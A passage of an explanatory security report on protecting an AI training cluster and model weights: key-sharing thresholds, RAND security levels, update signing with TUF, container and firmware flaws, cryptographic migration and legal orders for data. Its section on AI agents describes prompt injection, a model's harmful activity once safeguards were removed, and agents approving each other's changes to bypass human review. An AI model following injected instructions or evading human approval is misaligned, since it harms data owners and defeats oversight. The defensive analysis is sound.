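10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

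If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, the same reasoning gives the chance of finding at least three:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991, or 99.1%

Three of five is therefore both safer and more available than a single holder. Other arrangements give up more of one to get the other:

| Holders needed | Chance that the key falls | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
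| 1 of 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 59% |

These figures depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose three of the five holders approve requests through the same identity provider, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over. The attacker could then impersonate all three and would not need the other two, so the chance that the key is compromised rises to about 1.01%, roughly 130 times the original figure.

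A shared employer creates the same problem if one manager can order all three people to approve something. So does a shared legal jurisdiction, because one court can give all three the same order. The 2% does not apply to court orders, because they compel honest and careful holders too.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can use the key, and any three can block its use by refusing. No more than two holders should therefore share an employer, identity provider or foreign jurisdiction. If only two holders shared the identity provider in the example, an attacker who took it over would still need one of the other three. The chance that the key is compromised would be about 0.07%.

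The ministry could give two shares to its own officials, two to the national data protection authority and one to the state auditor, each with a separate login system. All five would still be in country A. That protects the records from a court in country B but not from A's own government, so the ministry has to decide which governments it wants the scheme to withstand.

### RAND's five security levels

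AI companies have a similar problem with their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels for the most advanced models, based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

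| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of key and identity controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keys in a key management system; a physical security key to log in for sensitive work |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several approve each full copy of the weights |
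| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

Control by several people begins at level 3, the first level designed to withstand insiders. At most 20 people can have the ability to copy the weights, 50 can have direct access on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on the weights if a cap on output keeps them from copying much. Nobody has permanent access. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any authorised copy.

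Some experts insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND responded that the number matters less if most people can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

The 24-hour wait at level 4 protects against approvals that are not independent. An attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The wait gives other staff time to notice and block it.

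Level 5 rules out any other way to recover the keys to the weights. A company at that level could still have a break-glass account for stopping machines, but not one for decrypting weights. With a 3-of-5 key, losing three shares would make the data permanently unrecoverable.

The higher levels are hard to meet on a rented cluster. At level 3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and the machines that store them may not also serve other organisations. At level 4, the hardware needs at least a separate room. RAND suspected that cloud providers' standard service couldn't meet level 4, though a more specialised service might. It considered level 5 unattainable in 2024.

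### Towards level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware.

Under the draft, companies would require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, especially operations involving the keys that protect them. They could enforce this by splitting keys or using approval software. For operations on weights, at least one approver would need the highest of five grades of staff vetting. Two authorised people would also have to be present in the protected areas at all times. Nobody could type commands freely on the machines that handle weights, which would run only code that staff had tested and signed beforehand.

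The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a foreign intelligence service. If it can't, a two-person rule may pair an honest employee with a spy, which is still better than letting the spy act alone.

Even perfect control of the keys would not stop a person from passing on, in a short conversation, some of the techniques used to build AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for such techniques.

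### What Anthropic requires, and what it leaves out

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The controls are mainly meant to protect against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

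This is the company's description of its own controls. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's policy covered "basic insider risk" but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy defined basic risk as coming from people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. Two-party authorisation might well stop a dishonest employee who did have such access, but the company hadn't committed to stopping one.

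The post's main argument is about rented clusters, where a company's weights can be no safer than the cloud provider's security allows. It argues that Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate spies at the companies that host its weights but probably couldn't do so, and it rejects the reply that the policy excludes this threat. The post gives no evidence of a theft, but its technical premise is sound. An approval rule constrains only people who have to use the approval system, and a provider's administrator who can replace a server's software through its management controller doesn't need approval from anyone at the AI company.

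There is little outside evidence about actual practice. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one of the SL5 Task Force's leaders said, without naming any company, that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common. That would fall short of RAND's level 2, which allows weights only on servers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The company says nobody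 took any weights. Two-party authorisation for weights wouldn't have helped, because the contractors could use the models without opening the weights.

### AI agents as privileged users

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. If the ministry let an agent restart failed jobs overnight, it would need credentials for the cluster. The agent would then be a privileged user, and an outsider might be able to control it just by writing something for it to read.

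*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) calls this kind of attack prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without any action by the user. The paper also cites a test in which more than 75% of malicious commands ran successfully on agents that were not isolated from the rest of the machine.

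The danger can come from an AI model as well as from an outside attacker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute saw "sustained, potentially harmful activity" when the model had internet access and its normal safeguards were removed.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat every advanced model as a possible insider threat. He wrote that the models need not be malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. The limits on what a model can reach and do must therefore be outside the model, where it can't change them. An authorised person should always be able to stop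 a model in the middle of a task, and no model should be the only check on its own work.

At an event in Sydney the following month, Nadella added that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would benefit if customers took this advice. The advice still follows from what companies already do with human administrators. An agent that borrows an engineer's account gets all the engineer's permissions, and the logs can't show which of the two acted.

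A separate identity for the ministry's agent would mean its own service account, with a token that expires within an hour and a role limited to one namespace. The short expiry mainly protects against theft of the token. It does little against prompt injection, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens while it follows the attacker's instructions. In that case, only narrow permissions limit the damage, and they are easy to get wrong. An agent that can create jobs can normally run them under any service account in the namespace, so the ministry would have to keep the account that can read the citizens' records in a different namespace or block the agent from using it.

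Agents can also undermine two-person approval. If an engineer's agent proposes a change and a colleague's agent approves it, the change may go through without any person having looked at it. If both agents run on the same model, one hidden instruction could mislead both, just as one compromised identity provider could undermine the separation between three key holders. The ministry could let agents propose changes but require a person with a physical security key to approve them.

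### Approvals in an emergency

Waiting for approvals can delay the response to an intrusion. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of two-person approval where safety requires an immediate response. The 99.1% figure may also be too high for an emergency at night. If each of the five holders were reachable only 60% of the time, the chance of reaching at least three would be about 68%.

Much of the problem disappears if stopping something requires fewer people than starting it. One official on duty could pause a job, suspend an account or disconnect the external key, while restoring access would take two people and deleting a key would take three of five. A malicious or mistaken official acting alone could leave 1,024 GPUs idle for a night, but couldn't read or destroy the records. Slow detection often does more harm than slow approval. In the contractors' case at Anthropic, the access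 lasted for weeks and containment took 90 minutes, so spending another ten minutes finding a second approver would have made little difference.

The objection is stronger when the emergency requires someone to unlock data or change the system. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) discusses the drone strikes that damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026. A customer who has to move to another region quickly needs someone with the authority to redirect traffic and approve privileged changes, and the paper recommends agreeing on these emergency powers in advance. The ministry could keep two approvers on call at all times and give them a break-glass account that can move encrypted data but not decrypt it. Restarting the training elsewhere would still require the key service to trust a new set of machines, and the ministry would probably be right to wait for the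 third holder before approving that.

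## Who may change the software

The ministry's three-of-five rule works only while the key service runs the software that the officials approved. An update can replace that software, and other updates can replace almost everything else on the cluster. *Patching authority* is the power to decide which software and firmware updates a cluster accepts, and when. It consists of four smaller powers, which different organisations often hold:

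- *Writing* an update means deciding what the new code does.
- *Signing* it means making machines accept it as genuine.
- *Installing* it means putting it on particular machines at a particular time.
- *Refusing or delaying* it means keeping the old version running.

NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, but somebody with administrator rights on the server normally has to install it. The provider can install the firmware but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

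### Who holds each power

The usual arrangement for the main layers of software looks like this:

| Software | Writes it | Signs it | Installs it on a managed cluster | Installs it on a self-run cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Kubernetes project, with the provider's additions | Provider if managed; Kubernetes project or a distributor if self-run | Provider | Customer |
| Operating system | Linux distributor or provider | Linux distributor or provider | Provider | Customer |
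| GPU driver and container toolkit | NVIDIA | NVIDIA or a distributor | Provider | Customer |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Provider | Provider if rented, customer if owned |
| Management controller (BMC) | Firmware supplier and server maker | Server maker | Provider | Usually provider if rented, customer if owned |

The *container toolkit* is NVIDIA software that gives a container (a program packaged with the files it needs) access to the server's GPUs.

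Whoever installs an update can generally refuse it. On a managed cluster, the customer can usually choose a maintenance window and postpone a control plane upgrade, but not indefinitely. Amazon's managed service has offered 14 months of standard support for each Kubernetes version and 12 more at a higher price, after which Amazon upgrades the control plane whether or not the customer is ready. Nobody forces an upgrade on a self-run cluster, but the Kubernetes project stops providing free fixes for each version after about 14 months.

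The ministry has one way to refuse an update that the provider has already installed. Its key service can withhold the keys to the citizens' records from any server whose attestation report shows a driver or firmware version that the ministry hasn't approved. The server then can't decrypt the records. The ministry can't refuse BMC firmware updates this way, because the CPU's and GPU's reports don't cover that firmware.

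### What a machine checks

A valid signature shows who released an update, but not whether the update is recent. A server that checked only signatures would accept last year's NVIDIA driver, including any flaws fixed since then, because its signature is still valid. Tricking a machine into installing an old version is called a *rollback attack*.

To prevent a rollback, the machine stores the highest version it has installed and rejects anything lower. Ordinary software can keep that number in a file, but an intruder with administrator rights could change it. Devices with stronger protection keep an *anti-rollback counter* in fuses, which the device can blow but never restore. If the counter stands at 4 and a firmware image has security version 3, the device rejects the image even though its signature is valid. This also means an owner can't return to version 3 if version 4 turns out to be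 faulty. Makers can limit this problem by raising the security version only when they fix a serious flaw.

An attacker can also just block new updates, so that the machine finds no newer version and treats itself as up to date. This is called a *freeze attack*. An *expiry date* on the list of current versions exposes the attack. If the list is valid for one day, a machine that can't get a new one by the next day can detect the problem.

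With a *threshold of signers*, the machine accepts an update only if it is signed with enough keys, such as two of three. A *transparency log* is a public record of every signed update, to which the operator can add entries but from which it can't remove any without detection. A machine that consults the log rejects an update with no entry, so a maker can't secretly prepare a special version for one customer, for example under a court order. The log combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint covers all the entries. To prove that an update is among about a million entries, the operator has to send only 20 fingerprints, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The log only records updates, so somebody still has to read it and ask about entries that look odd.

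Each of these checks depends on the program that carries it out. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, describes how node-forge, a JavaScript cryptography library, accepted forged signatures in its default configuration, even if no key had leaked.

### The Update Framework, step by step

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software updates that combines signatures, version checks, expiry dates and thresholds. AWS uses it for Bottlerocket, its operating system for servers that run containers. TUF's main idea is to give different keys different jobs, so that a thief with one of them can do only limited harm. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each with its own signed file:

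- *Root* lists the trusted keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- *Targets* lists the updates themselves, with the size and fingerprint of each.
- *Snapshot* lists the current version of every targets file.
- *Timestamp* identifies the current snapshot file and expires quickly.

Suppose the ministry runs a TUF repository for its cluster. It requires three of five root keys, two of three targets keys, one snapshot key and one timestamp key. The timestamp file is valid for a day, the snapshot file for a week and the targets file for three months. A server that has version 7 of the root file looks for a new GPU driver as follows:

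1. The server starts from the root file it already trusts. The first copy must reach it by a separate route, such as the original installation disk, according to the documentation on docs.rs for a TUF program called tough.
2. It asks for version 8 of the root file. If there is one, it must carry signatures from three of the root keys listed in version 7 and three of those listed in version 8. The server repeats this until there are no newer versions, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
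3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number hasn't gone down.
4. It downloads the snapshot file that the timestamp file identifies and makes the same checks. None of the version numbers listed inside may have gone down either.
5. It downloads the targets file, checks that the version matches the snapshot file, and checks the expiry date and the two signatures.
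6. It downloads the driver and compares its size and fingerprint with the entry in the targets file.

If any check fails, the server keeps its old driver and reports an error.

Now suppose a thief has stolen some of the keys and also controls the network connection to the repository:

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until the snapshot file expires, at most a week |
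| Snapshot | Nothing, because the timestamp file must identify the snapshot file |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new updates for up to three months, or offer a mixture of genuine files that the ministry never released together |
| Two targets keys | Nothing without the timestamp and snapshot keys |
| Timestamp, snapshot and two targets keys | Install any software |
| Three root keys | Appoint new keys for every role, then install any software |

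The timestamp and snapshot keys usually sign automatically on the repository's own server, so one break-in there would probably expose both. The ministry should therefore keep the targets keys offline, held by different people. If the ministry discovers a theft, the root holders publish a new root file without the stolen keys, and each server adopts it at step 2. If a thief took three root keys, someone would have to replace the root file by hand on all 128 servers.

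The Update Framework (TUF) can't stop an attacker on the network from blocking updates altogether. In an early version of its specification, the goal is only to ensure that the blockage is noticed.

The GPU driver normally arrives through a simpler system, in which the operating system's package manager checks one maker's signature on a list of packages. The ministry could add its own TUF repository, so that a server would need both NVIDIA's signature and the ministry's before installing a driver. Uptane, a related standard for cars, similarly uses one repository for the makers' approved software and another to specify which vehicle should install it.

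### Harm through a trusted channel

A harmful update can pass all of these checks. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in Orion, network management software from SolarWinds. They inserted it while SolarWinds' system was building the program, so the company signed the result and distributed it as usual. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. A transparency log would have shown an ordinary release. A second signer would have helped only if it had built its own copy of the program from the source code and compared that copy with SolarWinds' version.

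CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 involved no attacker. Many customers had set their machines to stay one version behind as a precaution, but that setting applied only to CrowdStrike's program. The fault was in a data file of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to everybody at once, so those customers had less power to delay updates than they thought. CrowdStrike later gave customers control over the timing of such files too.

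Delaying updates protects against only one of these dangers. A customer who held back every update for a day would have escaped CrowdStrike's mistake, because the damage was visible within minutes. Orion's backdoor began reaching customers in March 2020 and was discovered in December. To avoid it, a customer would have had to delay updates for almost nine months, going without security fixes during that time.

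### Harm from missed updates

Cloud providers often use containers to separate jobs on the same GPU server. All the containers on a server share its operating system, so a flaw in the software that sets them up can let a job reach the host. Researchers found two such flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit within a year.

CVE-2024-0132, disclosed in September 2024, was a timing flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, but a malicious container could change what the path pointed to in between. The container could then access the host's entire file system and use that access to take over the server. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so the company issued another in February 2025.

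Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the later flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz discovered and NVIDIA fixed in July 2025. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full administrator rights, and that program accepted settings from the container. With three lines in the file that defines a container, an attacker could use one of those settings to make the helper load the attacker's own code. The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* reports that it affected 37% of cloud environments.

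Far fewer were open to attack by strangers, because an attacker has to get their own container onto the server. The flaw was most dangerous for services that run many customers' containers on the same machines. As of 18 July 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. The ministry has its 128 servers to itself, but an engineer might still download a public container with hidden malicious code. That code could then take the tokens and data of every other job on the server where it runs.

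To fix the flaw, operators had to install version 1.17.8 of the toolkit or version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which manages NVIDIA's software on Kubernetes clusters (Positive Technologies, *PT-2025-29902*, 2025). On a managed cluster, the provider could do this for everyone, but on each self-run cluster someone had to notice the announcement and install the update. NVIDIA also published a setting that turned off the faulty step, so operators could protect themselves before testing the new version.

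Fixes for management controllers take longer to arrive because they pass through more companies. CVE-2024-54085, which let attackers skip the controller's login, was a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. It affected HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, among others. An internet-wide search in March 2025 found more than 1,000 controllers that attackers could reach directly, not counting the many more on internal networks. Eclypsium had warned in 2023 that two MegaRAC flaws could expose millions of devices, according to SecurityWeek.

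AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware and pass it to customers, who had to take machines out of service to install it. HPE and Lenovo were quick, but GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that other makers were slow. CISA confirmed on 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, that attackers were using the flaw. NIST's record shows that federal agencies had until 16 July to act. An agency that acted on that date would have run vulnerable controllers for 127 days after AMI released the fix.

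Downtime for updates needn't waste much computing time. Suppose a firmware update takes half an hour per server and the ministry's training job needs all 128 servers. Updating them one at a time would stop the job for 64 hours and waste about 65,500 GPU-hours. Updating them all together would waste only 512 GPU-hours, but one bad update could disable the whole cluster. Updating four servers first and then the other 124 would waste about 1,000 GPU-hours and let the ministry find most faults before they spread. The ministry would lose almost no computing time if it installed updates between training runs.

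### How AI changes the timing

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw that a patch removes. This takes skill and time, but AI models now reduce how much of each attackers need.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 after the model exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, according to Daily Signal (2026), a journal on AI and security. A flaw that a patch has already revealed should be easier to exploit. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI jointly warned about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combined automated and hands-on methods, although the automation may not have involved AI.

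This evidence concerns what attackers can do and doesn't measure how soon after a patch the first attack comes. But an operator who plans on having 106 days, as with the MegaRAC flaw, is relying on a figure from before these models existed. Waiting two weeks to see whether other customers have trouble with an update was always risky, and it is now riskier.

### Updating a cluster with no internet connection

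Some organisations keep their most sensitive clusters disconnected. An attacker then can't reach them from outside, but neither can an update. If the ministry disconnected its cluster, each batch of updates would go through these steps:

1. On a connected machine, staff download the updates, check the makers' signatures and scan the files for malicious code.
2. They carry the files in on a disk, or send them over a link that physically allows data to travel only inwards.
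3. A machine inside checks the signatures again, in case somebody altered the files on the way.
4. Staff install the updates on a few servers and run a short training job.
5. If the job works, two officials sign the approved batch with the ministry's targets keys, and the other servers install it.

The ministry needs its own internal repository because timestamp files expire. If the maker's timestamp file is valid for one day, it could expire before the disk arrives. The tough program lets an operator turn off the expiry check, but its documentation on docs.rs warns that this disables a protection against replayed old files. An internal repository can sign a new timestamp file every day without an outside connection.

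If the ministry imports updates every 30 days and tests them for 14, a fix released on a random day takes 29 days on average to reach the cluster, and 44 at worst. By comparison, federal agencies had 21 days to deal with the MegaRAC flaw after CISA confirmed the attacks. With weekly imports and three days of testing, the average would fall to 6.5 days and the maximum to 10, but staff would have to perform about 52 imports a year instead of 12.

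How much risk the delay adds depends on how an attacker would exploit the flaw. Being disconnected from the internet helps a great deal against a remote attack on the BMC, but much less against a malicious container, because staff may carry one in on the same disk as the updates. The ministry could keep monthly imports for routine updates and use a faster route for fixes for flaws that a container or data file could exploit.

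### How long a signing key has to last

Keys for software updates last much longer than Amazon's weekly token keys, because machines must already have the matching public key when an update arrives. When NVIDIA replaced the key for its Linux packages in April 2022, administrators had to install the new public key before their machines would accept more updates. Daily Signal reported that OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Mac software in April 2026 after a North Korea-linked attack on Axios, a widely used open-source program.

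Firmware keys are the hardest to replace because manufacturers often fix the public key, or its fingerprint, permanently in the chip. A server from 2026 may still be in use in the 2030s, so the matching private key has to stay secret and the signature algorithm has to stay secure for that long.

RSA is one of the most common signature methods. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can *factor* the number into those primes can work out the private key and sign updates without stealing it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), by an Anthropic researcher, gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found on 19 September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. The computation used idle GPUs and set the second record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis has warned that many organisations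 with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment still uses.

Modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896. That is roughly 35 doublings, so attackers would need about 35 years to close the gap if their computing power doubled every year and their methods stayed the same. The September records came from faster engineering of a known method, but a new method would make the estimate worthless.

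Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents reduced the computing needed to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them. Schneier describes an attack, based on research from 2007, that forged 1,024-bit signatures without the private key. It took 1,380 core-years of computing, about half of what it took to factor an 829-bit number in 2020. The attack works only on signatures without *padding*, the extra formatting that update systems normally add.

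On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued a more serious warning. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to new algorithms by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

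Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) points out that the NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods with much shorter keys than RSA, but still allowed larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Browser makers' later actions favour Valsorda's reading. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that Google's Chrome will stop trusting intermediate certificate authorities that use P-256, the most common of these curves, but will still trust those that use 2,048-bit RSA.

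If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could derive a signing key from the public key, which every machine has. An HSM wouldn't help, and neither would a TUF threshold if all the signers used the same curve. The ministry could require signatures from two keys based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

The replacements are *post-quantum* signatures, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which Anthropic and OpenAI say don't share the newly found weaknesses. NIST's main standard for them is ML-DSA. At its highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size is negligible for a driver of several hundred megabytes, but the signature may not fit in the small permanent memory of an older chip. For firmware, NSA guidance also allows LMS and XMSS, which rely only on well-understood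 fingerprint functions. Each LMS or XMSS key can safely sign only a limited number of updates, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice.

ML-DSA has also come under attack. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum method against the type of mathematics it relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the method would need vastly more computing than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. It still recommends adopting ML-DSA at the highest security level a system can support, preferably alongside a different kind of algorithm and in systems whose algorithms operators can replace quickly.

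Some hardware makes quick replacement impossible. Garrett says most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. That may be tolerable for a key that identifies one machine, since an attacker could probably extract it from the chip for tens of thousands of dollars anyway. It is much less tolerable for a firmware key, because an attacker who breaks it can sign updates for every machine of that model and so could justify spending far more.

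*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, which had planned to deprecate the older algorithms in 2030 and disallow them in 2035, is preparing a faster timetable. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cause outages, and an outage would be likely at a cluster whose operator replaced every signing key in one weekend. The ministry could begin with the keys it controls, such as those for its own repository, and test the change on a few servers. It depends on the chip and server makers for the firmware. Before it signs the contract, it should ask whether the machines can verify a post-quantum signature when they start, because some machines can't gain that ability through a later update.

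## Orders to hand over data

A government that wants the citizens' records can use a legal order to make any company with access to the data or keys hand them over. This is called *compelled disclosure*, and it doesn't require attacking the cluster.

A court enforces an order to hand over data by punishing whoever disobeys. It therefore needs power over a person or company that can get the data, wherever the server is. If an administrator in country B can copy a file from a disk in country A, a court in B can order the administrator's employer to produce it.

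*Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) traces this principle to a drug investigation in the 1980s. A US grand jury ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, to produce records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade this. The courts weighed the competing national interests, decided in favour of the American ones and held the bank in contempt.

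European governments do the same. Belgian courts have ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce data stored outside Belgium. The EU's "e-evidence" regulation, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is, as a Microsoft executive pointed out at a French parliamentary hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

### The CLOUD Act

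The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, during the US government's dispute with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland. An appeals court had ruled in 2016 that US warrants didn't reach those emails, but at least five federal courts elsewhere took the opposite view in similar cases. The Act's main provision, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. The Justice Department says the provision gave it no new authority. Hemmings and colleagues largely agree, because most courts had already reached the same result.

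The Act doesn't define the phrase. Possession and custody rarely cause disputes, but control often does. From older cases, Hemmings and colleagues conclude that courts look for legal control (a right to the data) and day-to-day control (handling it in practice), and that enough of either will do:

| Relationship | Would a US court find control? |
|---|---|
| US company and its foreign branch | Almost certainly |
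| US parent and its wholly owned foreign subsidiary | Almost certainly |
| Two companies with the same board and chief executive | Quite possibly |
| US contractor that routinely processes a foreign company's data | Quite possibly, even though the data isn't its own |
| US contractor that may open a foreign company's database but never has | Much less likely |
| US subsidiary and data held by its foreign parent | Only with further evidence, such as routine access |

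If country B were the United States, the ministry would therefore gain little from a contract with the provider's local subsidiary. Country B would find it harder to make a provider headquartered in A with a subsidiary in B hand over data, but it could still succeed.

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out the forms an order can take. The government can get the contents of a customer's files with a warrant from a judge, without notifying the customer. The statute also allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for contents if the customer gets notice, but after an appeals court ruling the Justice Department changed its practice and now seeks warrants. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, login times, network addresses and payment details, again without notice, so the ministry might never learn that an order existed.

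### How a provider can challenge an order

A provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order for contents on the ground that it conflicts with foreign law. It can do so only if the customer is not American and lives outside the United States, and if the order creates a real risk that the provider would break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Such a government has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. Britain and Australia were the first two countries to conclude agreements. The court weighs, among other things, each country's interests, the penalties the provider might face abroad and whether investigators could get the data another way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but doesn't normally have to produce it.

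If country A had no agreement, the provider could still invoke *comity*, the older principle that courts should respect other countries' laws where they can. The Bank of Nova Scotia made this argument and lost. With an agreement, A might also learn of the order, because the provider may tell a qualifying government about an order against one of its nationals or residents even when a court has imposed secrecy.

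### Section 702 after its repeal

A separate power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year, and the government then directed providers to help. Because the purpose was foreign intelligence, nobody had to suspect a crime.

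Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continues under existing orders and directives. These remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Providers can still challenge a directive before the special court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* cites a 2008 precedent in which the court made Yahoo comply even though an earlier surveillance law had expired.

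The current authority ends on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were pushing to renew it before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill.

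If Congress doesn't renew Section 702 of FISA, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect a foreign company much more than the ministry, because FISA counts foreign governments and their departments as foreign powers. It is less clear that such an order could reach servers in country A, because the part of FISA that provides for these orders mainly governs surveillance inside the United States.

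The ministry might not have avoided Section 702 by renting space in a data centre and installing its own servers either. Rogers argues that companies that rent out only space and power are typically outside the CLOUD Act because they don't manage their customers' data. But in 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to many other companies with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. Any renewal could change that definition.

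### Britain and China

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption that it applied, but doesn't itself require it to hand over data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

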